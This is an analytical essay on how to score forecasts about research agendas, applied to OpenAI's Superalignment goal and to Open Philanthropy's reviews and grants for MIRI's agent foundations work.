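A programme's by-products help justify starting it only to the extent that people could have expected them at the time. Nobody backed the vortex theory of atoms to get a theory of knots. A funder can reasonably expect able people working on hard problems to discover something useful, but that is equally true of the other projects they might work on, so it gives no reason to choose one project over another.

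## How should forecasts of an agenda's success be scored afterwards?

If people wrote down how likely they thought an agenda was to succeed, we can score their forecasts with a scoring rule, which gives each forecast a number that depends on both the probability and the result. This is better than counting everyone who gave a failed agenda less than a 50% chance as right and everyone who gave it more as wrong. That method would treat a forecast of 49% the same as one of 1%, and would ignore that a forecast of 60% allowed a 40% chance of failure.

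### Two scoring rules

The best-known rule is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, who published it in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. Let p be the probability that a forecaster gave to success, and let o be 1 if the agenda succeeds and 0 if it fails. Then:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

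logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual result)

Here too, lower is better.

| Forecast of success | Brier score if it fails | Brier score if it succeeds | Logarithmic score if it fails | Logarithmic score if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 25% | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.51 |

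The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most in how they penalize misplaced certainty. Someone who gives an agenda zero chance of success and then sees it succeed gets a bad Brier score, but their logarithmic penalty is infinite, so no number of accurate forecasts afterwards can improve their average.

Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they really believe. Some natural rules are not proper. Suppose your penalty were the distance between your forecast and the result, and you believed that an agenda had a 10% chance of success. If you said 10%, your penalty would be 0.9 one time in ten and 0.1 the rest of the time, which is 0.18 on average. If you said 0%, your average penalty would be only 0.10, so you would score better by exaggerating.

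Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes an agenda has probability q of succeeding and reports p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when p equals q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% can expect 0.09 for reporting 10% and 0.10 for reporting 0%.

### One failure and many

That difference is small, so it takes many forecasts to expose false certainty. If an agenda really has a 10% chance, then nine times in ten the person who said 0% will get a better score than the person who said 10%. Even over ten such agendas, if they are independent, there is a 35% chance that all of them fail and the person who always said 0% scores better. When an agenda fails, whoever gave it the lowest probability gets the best score, whether or not they had any reason for that forecast.

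Scores can also make a single failure seem more informative than it is. After a failure, the Brier score of a 60% forecast of success is 36 times as large as that of a 10% forecast. But the two forecasters gave failure probabilities of 40% and 90%, so the failure favors the second forecaster by a likelihood ratio of only 2.25.

Suppose one forecaster gave an agenda a 10% chance of success, another gave it 25%, and it failed. The ratio of the probabilities they gave to failure is 90 ÷ 75, or 1.2. If you trusted them equally beforehand, the first now has a 55% chance of being the better judge. Ten independent failures with the same forecasts would raise the ratio to 1.2 to the tenth power, or about 6, and that chance to 86%. If one of the ten had succeeded, the ratio would be only about 2, because a success favours the second forecaster by a factor of 2.5. The difference between the two forecasters'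 total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of this ratio, so the scores give the same comparison.

Some disagreements between forecasters would take too long to settle. If one forecaster gives each agenda a 1% chance of success and another gives it 10%, each failure favours the first by a ratio of only 1.1, so it would take 32 failures in a row to favour the first by 20 to 1. The failures would also have to be independent. Five agendas that end because the same donor goes bankrupt are closer to one failure than to five.

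Forecasts are well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives the example of generals who predict the results of their battles. If they are well calibrated, they should win about 70% of the battles in which they give themselves a 70% chance.

If one in ten projects succeeds, a forecaster who gives every project a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between them. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that a good forecaster also needs discrimination, the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. Suppose a second forecaster gives 20 of every 100 projects a 40% chance, and 8 of them succeed. She gives the other 80 a 2.5% chance, and 2 of them succeed. She is also calibrated, but her average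 Brier score is 0.068, compared with the first forecaster's 0.09 (lower is better).

Nobody can show calibration or discrimination with one forecast about one agenda, but a forecaster's record on other questions may be some evidence of skill. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, describe a contest that the American intelligence services sponsored from 2011 to 2013, with more than 200 questions on subjects such as oil prices and changes of government. Each year the winning team put the top 2% of its forecasters to work together. If these forecasters had only been lucky, their scores should have got worse the next year, but they didn't. So some people forecast better than others, at least on questions that are soon settled. It is less clear that someone good at predicting oil prices can also predict whether mathematicians will find a theory of ideal agents.

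### Forecasts that nobody can score

Most statements about an agenda's prospects include no probability. Tetlock and colleagues note that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on the context. They also mention forecasts that hold only if everything else stays the same, which never happens outside a laboratory.

Forecasters should name a specific result and a person outside the agenda who will decide whether the researchers have reached it. A probability is not useful if the target is as vague as MIRI's 2014 promise to make later work easier.

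The forecast also needs a date. A forecast that an agenda will eventually succeed can't be shown wrong while anybody is still working on it. Even a dated forecast may take decades to score, but forecasters can give several dates. A person who gives an agenda a 50% chance of success by 2050 might also give it 5% by 2030 and 20% by 2040, so others can start checking in 2030. These forecasts aren't independent, so they don't count as three separate tests.

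Scoring is also difficult because forecasters can influence the outcomes they forecast. A funder who gives an agenda a 2% chance of success may refuse to support it, and the agenda then fails for lack of money. The funder gets an excellent Brier score, but the failure is little evidence of whether the agenda would have succeeded with the money. Conversely, a founder's optimistic forecast can make success more likely by attracting staff and donations.

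A conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome if some condition is met, separates these questions. The funder could say "15% with ten researchers for ten years, and 1% without them". Only one of the two conditions can come true, so the other half of the forecast can't be scored. If funders support only the agendas they like, they will never learn whether they were right about the ones they rejected. They could find out by choosing among borderline proposals at random and then scoring their forecasts for the ones they fund.

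### OpenAI's four-year goal

Even a forecast with a deadline may not be possible to score. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", where superintelligence means AI much smarter than people. The company planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use large amounts of computing power to have it do much of the work. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023.

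OpenAI was more specific than most founders of an agenda. It added in a footnote that a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. That means OpenAI alone can't decide whether it succeeded, though the footnote doesn't specify who belongs to the community or how many of them have to agree. OpenAI also gave no probability of success. It said that the goal was incredibly ambitious and that success wasn't guaranteed, but that it was optimistic, which could mean 55% or 90%.

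It was also somewhat unclear which problem the team was trying to solve. In an interview soon after the announcement, Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, said that he didn't know how to align a system vastly smarter than people. He said the team fundamentally needed only to align the next generation of models, which he thought was substantially easier. If the team had done that and nothing more by 2027, people could have argued for years about whether it had reached its goal.

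OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, about ten months into the four years. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the promised computing power.

If the goal was a forecast that this team would solve the problem, it failed. If it was a forecast that somebody would solve it by July 2027, it is too early to score. But OpenAI wrote that "a focused, concerted effort" could solve the problem, which is a conditional forecast, and OpenAI itself controlled the condition. If Fortune's sources are right, OpenAI never made that effort, so the forecast can't be scored.

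The ten months are also very weak evidence about whether the plan was sound. If a sound plan had a 50% chance of success within four years, at a constant rate, and an unsound plan had no chance, ten months without a solution would lower the probability that the plan was sound only from 50% to 46%. The drop would be even smaller if the team was short of computing power.

A conditional forecast can't be scored if nobody met its condition, so OpenAI's optimistic forecast counts as neither a near success nor a failed prediction.

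### How experts defend failed forecasts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began recording what experts do when their forecasts fail. Over almost 20 years he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to Tetlock and colleagues and Collins. A typical question offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, holding or gaining ground at the next election. The experts divided ten points among the outcomes by how likely they thought each was. On average they did barely better than giving every outcome the same chance, and worse than a simple rule that the recent past will continue.

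Once the results were known, Tetlock asked experts what they now thought. Some had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. Many of these said they had been almost right, because a coup by hardliners nearly succeeded in 1991. Experts on South Africa who had expected white minority rule to continue tended to say that it would have continued without two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela. Others said that they had only got the timing wrong and the event would still happen, or blamed an outside shock that nobody could have foreseen.

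The experts who had been most confident were the most likely to use such defences, and those who relied on them heavily tended not to lose confidence afterwards. Tetlock also calculated how much experts should have changed their minds according to Bayes' rule. Collins reports that "foxes", who drew on many different ideas, made about 59% of the change the rule called for. "Hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything, made only 19% of it and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

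For example, suppose you are 80% sure of a theory, and then something happens that had a 20% chance if the theory is right and a 60% chance if it is wrong. Your confidence should fall to 57%. A typical fox's would fall to about 66%, and a typical hedgehog's to about 76%.

### When an excuse is legitimate

None of this proves that the defences were false. The coup of 1991 did happen, and someone who had seen the strength of the hardliners understood something other observers may have missed. In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002), Tetlock treats the rationality of these defences as a question to investigate, separate from how often experts use them and how well the defences protect the experts' confidence.

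Some of Tetlock's evidence suggests that the defences were at least partly self-serving. Experts often asked to be excused for their own near misses, but almost none said that other people's should be excused. Some claimed to have made "the right mistake", because it was safer to overestimate a danger than to underestimate it. When he adjusted the scores to allow for this, the hedgehogs still did worse than the foxes. Others said that the questions covered too short a period and that long-term trends would prove them right. But the hedgehogs held such different political views that only a few of them could be right about the long term.

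One way to test an excuse is to check whether the forecaster stated it beforehand as a condition. Suppose the founder of an agenda forecasts a 60% chance of success, provided that the main donor stays for ten years. If the donor leaves after three, the condition was not met and the forecast is not scored. If the founder gave 60% without conditions, the forecast is still scored, because that number should already have allowed for the chance that donors leave. Forecasters can't list every possible disaster in advance, but they can include the chance of an unlisted one in their probability.

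It also helps to ask whether the forecaster applies the same condition to successes. Suppose that someone gives each of 20 agendas a 60% chance, and only 8 (40%) succeed, which suggests overconfidence. She then says that 6 of the 12 failures shouldn't count because those agendas lost their main donor. This leaves 8 successes out of 14, or 57%, and she looks well calibrated. But if 4 of the successful agendas also lost their main donor, leaving those out too gives her 4 successes out of 10, which is 40% again.

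The same test applies to other excuses. A forecaster who wants credit for an agenda that almost succeeded should accept less credit for one that almost failed. A forecaster who says an agenda is merely late should admit a timing error when a result arrives twenty years early.

If an excuse passes both tests, the forecast should be left out of the forecaster's record, not counted as a success. A near miss, like a partial result, supports the forecaster's view only if it would have been surprising had that view been wrong. A coup by Soviet hardliners arguably meets this standard. A researcher's feeling of having been close to a proof usually doesn't, because people on the wrong track often feel the same.

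### How predictable is research?

We should judge a bad forecast less harshly if nobody could have done much better. Funders predict the results of research whenever they choose between proposals, and Li and Agha (2015) checked how well they do it. They followed more than 130,000 grants that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, awarded between 1980 and 2008 after panels of scientists had scored the proposals. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse led on average to 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. This remained true after Li and Agha allowed for the applicants' earlier publications and grants, their institutions and the stage of their careers, so the panels were not just favouring well-known applicants.

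Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20% and found that the scores were poor at separating the more productive projects from the less productive ones. *Research Funding*, which argues for awarding some grants by lottery, goes further, describing the panels' predictions within this group as scarcely better than chance. It cites two earlier studies, of more than 400 and 1,492 applications, that also found little predictive power.

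These findings are compatible, because a real difference in averages can still be little help in predicting which of two grants will do better. Suppose citations vary so much that one grant in six gets more than 2.7 times the typical number. If two grants' scores differ by one standard deviation, and the worse score means 15% fewer citations on average, the grant with the better score will get more citations only about 55% of the time. Fang and colleagues also considered only proposals that had already scored well. Reviewers may be able to reject hopeless proposals without being able to rank the good ones, and nobody knows how most of the proposals NIH rejected would have turned out.

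Citations and patents are also an imperfect measure of success. Flanagan, a commentator quoted in Chemistry World's *Statistical analysis finds high peer review scores are linked to more ‘impactful’ research*, points out that transformative research may take longer to have a measurable impact, or may never show up in these figures. He adds that the results come from one funder in one country. Even a panel that predicted citations perfectly might fail to predict whether an agenda would reach its main aim.

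Experts do better when they predict the result of a single experiment. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics to predict how hard online workers would try at a dull typing task under 15 different incentives. The average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts with more citations or a higher academic rank were no more accurate than the others. But the experts had a great advantage over anyone judging a new agenda, because they knew exactly what task the workers would do and how the economists would measure the results.

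Forecasts of AI progress have been less accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records when an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. An AI did so in July 2025. The institute reported that year that the experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by 2025, and the skilled forecasters 2.3%. Both groups did badly, but the result favours the experts by 3.7 to 1. Seven failures would provide less evidence than this in favour of a forecaster who gave each a 10% chance of success over one who gave each 25%.

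The institute could check these forecasts after three years because it had asked about a specific result by a near date. Funders could ask an agenda's proponents and critics for similar forecasts about its first problem. If two of them both give the main aim a 10% chance, the agenda's failure can't show who forecast better, but the result on the first problem may.

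## How did forecasts about agent foundations turn out?

Few people gave numerical forecasts for agent foundations while MIRI was working on it. The best-documented forecasts come from dealings between MIRI and Open Philanthropy, a funder that favours long shots. Open Philanthropy reviewed the agenda in 2016, and one of its programme officers published his own probabilities the next year. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, predicted what the reviewers would think, and two observers bet on what Open Philanthropy would think next.

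### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how much progress MIRI had made on the agenda and how much the agenda could reduce the risks from advanced AI. MIRI sent it five recent pieces of work from HRAD, the core of the agenda: four papers and an unpublished result, logical induction. MIRI favoured work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request, because the funder wanted to know what an extra researcher would contribute.

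Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them reviewed each paper. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from eight outside academics (seven computer science professors and a graduate student). MIRI had not written up logical induction and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so no outsider reviewed it. Instead, Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, heard a presentation of it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

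The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers thought that an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might have produced about as much in one to three years. The exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Kumar on a system that can check proofs about programs that check proofs. Its outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

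The advisers generally did not believe solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for making AI safe. Open Philanthropy concluded that the agenda had little potential compared with other research it might support, but called this conclusion particularly tentative. Some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable if MIRI pursued them effectively.

Open Philanthropy therefore gave MIRI $500,000 instead of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It still made a grant because it thought its assessment might be wrong, wanted more people with different approaches working on AI safety, and credited MIRI with explaining the alignment problem early. Part of the money also compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

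The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if people developed transformative AI within 20 years through deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Transformative AI is Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. As of October 2026, deep learning has produced far more capable systems than existed in 2016, but it has not yet changed the world on that scale. It could still do so by 2036. Even then, we could not score the forecast exactly, because "especially unlikely" is not a probability.

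### What could a bad review show?

Before the review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress.

If bad reviews were equally likely whether or not MIRI was making progress, they would be no evidence either way. But good reviews would then be equally likely in both cases too, so MIRI could not have cited praise as evidence of progress.

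A weaker version of the prediction is more plausible. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of being impressed if MIRI has made progress and a 10% chance if it hasn't. An unimpressed reviewer then raises the odds that MIRI has made no progress by a factor of about 1.3 (90 ÷ 70), while an impressed one raises the odds that it has made progress by a factor of 3. If the reviewers judged independently, one impressed reviewer would outweigh four unimpressed ones.

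Open Philanthropy said it saw no compelling alternative to the reviews beyond what it was already doing, such as talking at length with MIRI's staff. Christiano had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. We would expect this if the work's value were hard to see at first. But Christiano had also collaborated with MIRI, so he may have liked the work because he already shared some of MIRI's outlook.

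Reviewers could judge whether a proof was correct without sharing that outlook. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), Soares reproduces the predictions he made beforehand. One of the papers was about predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish, and Soares wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called its result incorrect. An outside review in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) found several gaps in the proof. The reviewer said the result was not established, though the proof could probably be repaired with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague published clarifications.

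People found it harder to agree on what the difficulty of the mathematics showed. Another outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive that paper's main results in a day or two. Yudkowsky had already warned that such reactions might mean little. He expected techniques that people could use in a safe AI to have very simple cores, and he expected reviewers who had not struggled with the problem to think they could have found them. He took complicated proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused about a subject. He may have been right, but then outsiders needed a way to recognise progress other than by the difficulty of the mathematics.

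Two of the reviewed papers each formalised one part of good reasoning about unproved statements. The method in *Inductive Coherence* respected the logical relations between statements, while the method in the online-learning paper learned from patterns in which statements turned out to be true. Soares did not find either paper compelling on its own, but he was interested that the obvious methods for the two tasks did not combine. MIRI (2016) reported that these papers led directly to logical induction, which achieved both tasks.

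One outside reviewer predicted that the methods and results of the online-learning paper would not lead to significant future work. If logical induction is significant, that forecast was wrong. One of the advisers, whose forecast was better, was not optimistic about *Inductive Coherence* but thought MIRI's difficulty in reconciling the two kinds of reasoning might be more interesting than the paper itself, and could imagine it leading to something more exciting. The adviser had learned of this difficulty from MIRI's public blog post, so at least one sceptical outsider could see where the work might lead.

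### Scoring Soares's predictions

Soares gave the probabilities that an outside reviewer would find each paper "good", "meh" or "bad". The reviewers didn't use these labels, so the last column of this table is a judgement based on what they wrote.

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | Outside reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar on proof checking | 10% | 65% | 25% | one good |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | one meh, one either meh or bad |
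| Online-learning paper | 8% | 57% | 35% | two bad |

Soares's average logarithmic score, where lower is better, is 1.08 if we count the doubtful review as "meh" and 1.30 if we count it as "bad". Someone who gave each label a one-in-three chance would have scored 1.10, so Soares did about as well as that or somewhat worse. His largest penalty came from the review praising Fallenstein and Kumar, an outcome he had thought unlikely. Without that review, his average would be 0.78 or 1.05, respectively.

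Five reviews are far too few to show whether Soares is a good forecaster, and he had warned that he hadn't thought too hard about the numbers. He said afterwards that the reviews were mostly in line with his predictions, but that is more accurate of his descriptions of the reviews than of his percentages. For example, he had expected reviewers to complain that the online-learning paper ignored obvious simplifications, and one reviewer asked why it hadn't used the simplest standard algorithm. Soares replied that this algorithm fails on an example in the paper.

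He also gave a 70% chance that Christiano would consider the two papers together legitimate progress on logical uncertainty. This forecast was a better test of MIRI's claim that its work needed an informed reader. But outsiders can't score it, because Open Philanthropy published the reviews without names and only three of the four advisers let it publish theirs.

### Dewey's four probabilities

In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of HRAD that included four probabilities. He put question marks after two of them, 25% and 75%, and thought it very likely that parts of his assessment would turn out to be mistaken or miscalibrated.

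| Probability | Claim | Condition met by October 2026? | Can we score it? | Brier score if true | Brier score if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 25% | HRAD will be applicable to early advanced AI | unclear | only if today's AI counts as advanced and the theory need not be mature | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| about 20% | A mature theory would significantly help researchers build aligned AI, if they did relatively little other alignment research | no | no | 0.64 | 0.04 |
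| about 10% | A mature theory would significantly help, once other alignment research is taken into account | only in part | no | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 75% | Other research is more promising than HRAD | no condition | only with an agreed test | 0.06 | 0.56 |

The 25% forecast is the easiest to score, though only on a loose reading. HRAD has not so far provided a useful description of how the leading AI models of 2026 reason, so if those models count as early advanced AI, Dewey scores 0.06. But he may have meant that even a finished theory would probably not apply to such systems. In that case we can't score the forecast, because nobody has finished the theory.

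Neither of the 20% forecast's two conditions came true. HRAD did not become a mature theory, and researchers did a great deal of other alignment work. For the 10% forecast, which Dewey considered the one that mattered for decisions, the other research took place, but HRAD is still not a mature theory.

In his 10% forecast, Dewey was estimating how much a mature theory would help, and MIRI stopped before it had one. The agenda's failure to make AI safe therefore doesn't justify giving the forecast a score of 0.01. The agenda's chance of success would be his 10% multiplied by the chance that the theory would mature, for which he published no figure. If that chance was 20%, for example, the agenda had a 2% chance of success.

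If other research had a 75% chance of making HRAD unnecessary, whether or not a mature theory would otherwise have helped, the 20% would fall to 5%, not 10%. So Dewey probably thought either that HRAD might still help in some cases where other research did well, or that the two chances were connected. Either would make his numbers consistent, but a reader who treated the 75% as the chance that HRAD would be unnecessary would misunderstand him.

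It is unclear what would make the 75% forecast true. Dewey was mainly thinking of training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and he was highly confident that something in this general area would work. Companies now train their models partly on human examples and feedback. If the test is which kind of research AI developers used more by 2026, the forecast came true and scores 0.06. If the test is whether such training can keep AI safe once it is much more capable than people, nobody knows yet.

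This forecast may also have been the main point on which Dewey and MIRI disagreed. Dewey wasn't sure how far they disagreed about whether HRAD would apply to early advanced AI, but he thought they might disagree more about whether other research could succeed. A year earlier, Soares had guessed that he and Open Philanthropy's advisers mostly disagreed about how hard it is to align AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and about how much basic research can change which kind of AI comes first. MIRI could therefore have accepted Dewey's 20% and still worked on HRAD, because it thought everything else was even less likely to succeed.

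Dewey said he would raise his estimate if theories like HRAD were used to explain or fix problems in real AI systems. If he and MIRI had each given a probability of this happening by 2022, we could now compare how accurate their forecasts were.

### A larger grant and a bet

Dewey's 10% was high enough that he wanted Open Philanthropy to support some work on HRAD. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this work and was ambivalent about helping it expand. But in October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years. This was $1.25 million a year, not far below the $1.5 million a year it had declined to give in 2016. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, the grant covered about half the budget MIRI expected to need and depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere.

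Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) attributes the change largely to one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy had not found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's work. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it now saw a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

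If 30% of such researchers would be impressed by real progress and 10% by work without it, one enthusiastic review multiplies the odds of real progress by 3. But this assumes that Open Philanthropy asked only one person. If it had asked ten and reported that at least one was enthusiastic, the factor would be only about 1.5, because it would have had a 65% chance of finding an enthusiast even without progress.

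In 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended another $2,652,500 over two years. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) explains that the funder saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and that a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $7,703,750, which brought its four grants for general support to about $14.6 million. MIRI could spend the money on any of its work, including the confidential programme, so the grants don't show that Open Philanthropy had come to think highly of agent foundations.

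The funder also forecast its own behaviour. In 2016 it saw a strong chance that it would renew the grant the next year, and it did. It also said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later unless it saw a stronger case for the research. It kept renewing. Whether that contradicts the forecast depends on whether one enthusiastic review made the case strong enough.

After reading the 2016 review, a critic of MIRI bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not evaluate MIRI's research more favourably. The loser would pay a charity of the winner's choice. The critic later announced that Shulman had won, and the $1,000 went to MIRI. The critic took the result as a sign that MIRI was doing better than he had supposed.

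This bet was much easier to settle than Dewey's forecasts, because its terms named a judge and an event likely to happen soon. But we can't tell from an even-odds bet exactly what either person believed. Shulman presumably thought a better review was more likely than not, and the critic thought the opposite. If both had been close to 50%, each would have a Brier score of about 0.25 and the bet would hardly distinguish them.

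The bet was also about a funder's opinion, not about whether the research would make AI safe. Shulman needed only a slightly more favorable review to win. After a harsh first review, the next one will often be more favorable even if the work hasn't improved, because the first reviewers may have been unusually hard to please. So the critic's loss is some evidence that he underestimated how much Open Philanthropy's opinion would improve, but only weak evidence about agent foundations.

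### MIRI's own odds

MIRI does not seem to have published a probability that agent foundations would reach its main aim. The closest thing is a claim by Yudkowsky and others that MIRI as a whole had a "medium" probability of success. In 2013, the LessWrong post *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* asked what this estimate was based on and what would count as success.

The replies did not settle either question. One commenter called such estimates "wasted motion" and complained that the question forces people to appear arrogant. Another answered that the estimates help anyone choosing between ways to reduce the risk from AI. Yudkowsky added that he would not count his life wasted if others reused the work after MIRI had ended, or if later historians concluded that MIRI had mattered. That hope is reasonable, but it sets no date and almost any lasting influence could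 satisfy it.

A research fellow at MIRI who joined the discussion estimated that MIRI's existence had lowered the risk of catastrophe, but by less than ten percentage points. His estimate covers everything MIRI did, including its success in drawing attention to the problem. Nobody can score it, because we can't observe a world without MIRI.

After MIRI had added its machine-learning agenda, one of its staff said it had a "decent" chance of success compared with other ways of reducing the risk. The same person thought humanity's overall chance was fairly low, so "decent" might have meant 3% or 30%.

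Without a published probability of success, we can't tell whether MIRI was overconfident about agent foundations. If it had given the agenda a 50% chance of reaching its main aim by 2024, the failure would count somewhat against its judgement, but at 10% it would hardly count at all. Critics can now remember MIRI as having promised success, and defenders can remember it as having always expected to fail, with no forecast to check either memory against.

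## Was agent foundations unsound from the start?

Critics have accused agent foundations of all four faults: a false premise, an unattainable target, an unsuitable method and a bad bet. Nearly everyone in the argument has a stake in it. Soares was running MIRI when he defended the agenda against Dewey in 2017. Dewey worked for Open Philanthropy, which recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI that year. His view of the alternatives drew heavily on Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy and worked at OpenAI.

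Richard Ngo, who wrote the 2026 retrospective on AI alignment, has worked on agent foundations for about two years and admits that readers could see his praise as "talking my book". He was fairly dismissive of the field during his first five years in AI safety. Vanessa Kosoy, who helped invent infra-Bayesianism, used to be on MIRI's payroll and runs her own research programme in the area.

These interests don't make anyone's argument wrong, but it deserves notice when people speak against their own side. Kosoy does this when she criticises MIRI. So does the early contributor who called agent foundations "only" a fun field of mathematics and philosophy, and who admits to an allergy to overselling work they love.

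### Would the theory help?

The premise of agent foundations has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that a theory of ideal agents would help people make AI safe. The stronger version is that without such a theory, advanced AI will very probably cause a catastrophe.

Dewey pieced together MIRI's case for the stronger version. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and after some point people may be unable to intervene. Designers without a satisfactory account of how the system should reason will make mistakes, and even minor mistakes could be disastrous. Soares thought this was a decent summary, but said that by "minor mistakes" he meant early design decisions that only look small. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Attackers were still exploiting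 the consequences decades later. Soares did not think an AI's code had to be free of bugs.

Dewey's main objection was that he could find no case where this kind of theory had helped with a real AI system. He was looking for a complete set of axioms for some part of reasoning that somebody had used to predict, explain or fix a fault, or to design a system that avoided one. The closest examples were Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI, and neither seemed to have been used this way. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI inspired their work, but MIRI was claiming much more for its theories than inspiration. He also doubted that a theory would still be useful after somebody had simplified it enough to run. You may be able to describe a neural network as a rough version of Solomonoff's predictor, but you probably can't use that description to predict how the network will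 fail.

This objection doesn't depend on hindsight. Dewey published it seven years before MIRI stopped supporting the work, and Solomonoff's predictor was nearly fifty years old when MIRI began the work. MIRI could have considered the same evidence in 2013. How much that evidence should have counted depends on how hard anyone had tried to apply such theories, and Dewey conceded that perhaps nobody had tried hard enough.

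Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that researchers already used, such as preferring simpler hypotheses and searching ahead through possible actions. He thought Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better precedents. Bayesian reasoning, for instance, helps researchers justify some machine-learning methods, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way. He also thought people often need basic theory to know which formal tools suit a problem and whether they are making progress on it.

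That is a good defence of theory in general, and Dewey agreed that basic science has an outstanding record, but it is a weaker defence of this theory. Soares chose his precedents only from theories that had already proved useful. Bayes' rule is also most helpful when a designer chooses how the system draws its conclusions, whereas a large neural network's way of reasoning is produced by training. And a good theory can mislead researchers, as it did in the 1990s, when Saurous's laboratory preferred convex methods to neural networks partly because convex methods had better theory.

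Dewey also asked which failures the research was supposed to prevent. MIRI's side answered that a problem on its list seldom corresponds to one failure. Understanding counterfactuals, it said, would help people understand advanced AI generally, and so help them deal with deception, unstable goals and much else. Basic science often works like this, but it is hard to see what could count against the claim, because MIRI can say that people need the theory now if AI systems deceive their makers and will need it later if the systems don't.

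Dewey's other objection was that HRAD had few supporters among AI researchers. He knew this kind of evidence could mislead, because he was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few philosophers had taken it up. He blamed that on social barriers and poor communication. He didn't think these fully explained the AI researchers' lack of interest, since the 2016 reviewers had mostly understood the papers, and outsiders were publishing on other problems MIRI had raised, such as corrigibility. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists several groups of problems that appear in more than one organisation's agenda, and HRAD is MIRI's name for one of them. Other researchers therefore shared some of MIRI's questions, even if they doubted its way of answering them.

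On this evidence, it was reasonable in 2013 to think that a theory of ideal agents might help, though the support was thin. The stronger premise, that catastrophe was very likely without the theory, was much harder to justify because it required confidence that no other approach would work. MIRI's leaders allowed some chance that one would, but they didn't know of any. One alignment researcher complained that everybody they knew in the field, apart from a core group at MIRI, thought it possible to align AI built with existing methods, even if it might be very hard. Without the stronger premise, the agenda could still be worth pursuing, but it would be much less urgent.

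### Is there a theory to find?

The sceptic who thought intelligence too complicated for theories like those of physics also thought it would be more relevant to study human intelligence more closely. Ngo gave the reply about Newton and Darwin, but two of his other examples suit his case better because they are about reasoning and choice. They are Turing's account of computation and expected utility theory, in which a rational agent weighs the value of each outcome by its probability. Both were well known in 2013, so MIRI had some reason to think that more of the subject would turn out to be simple.

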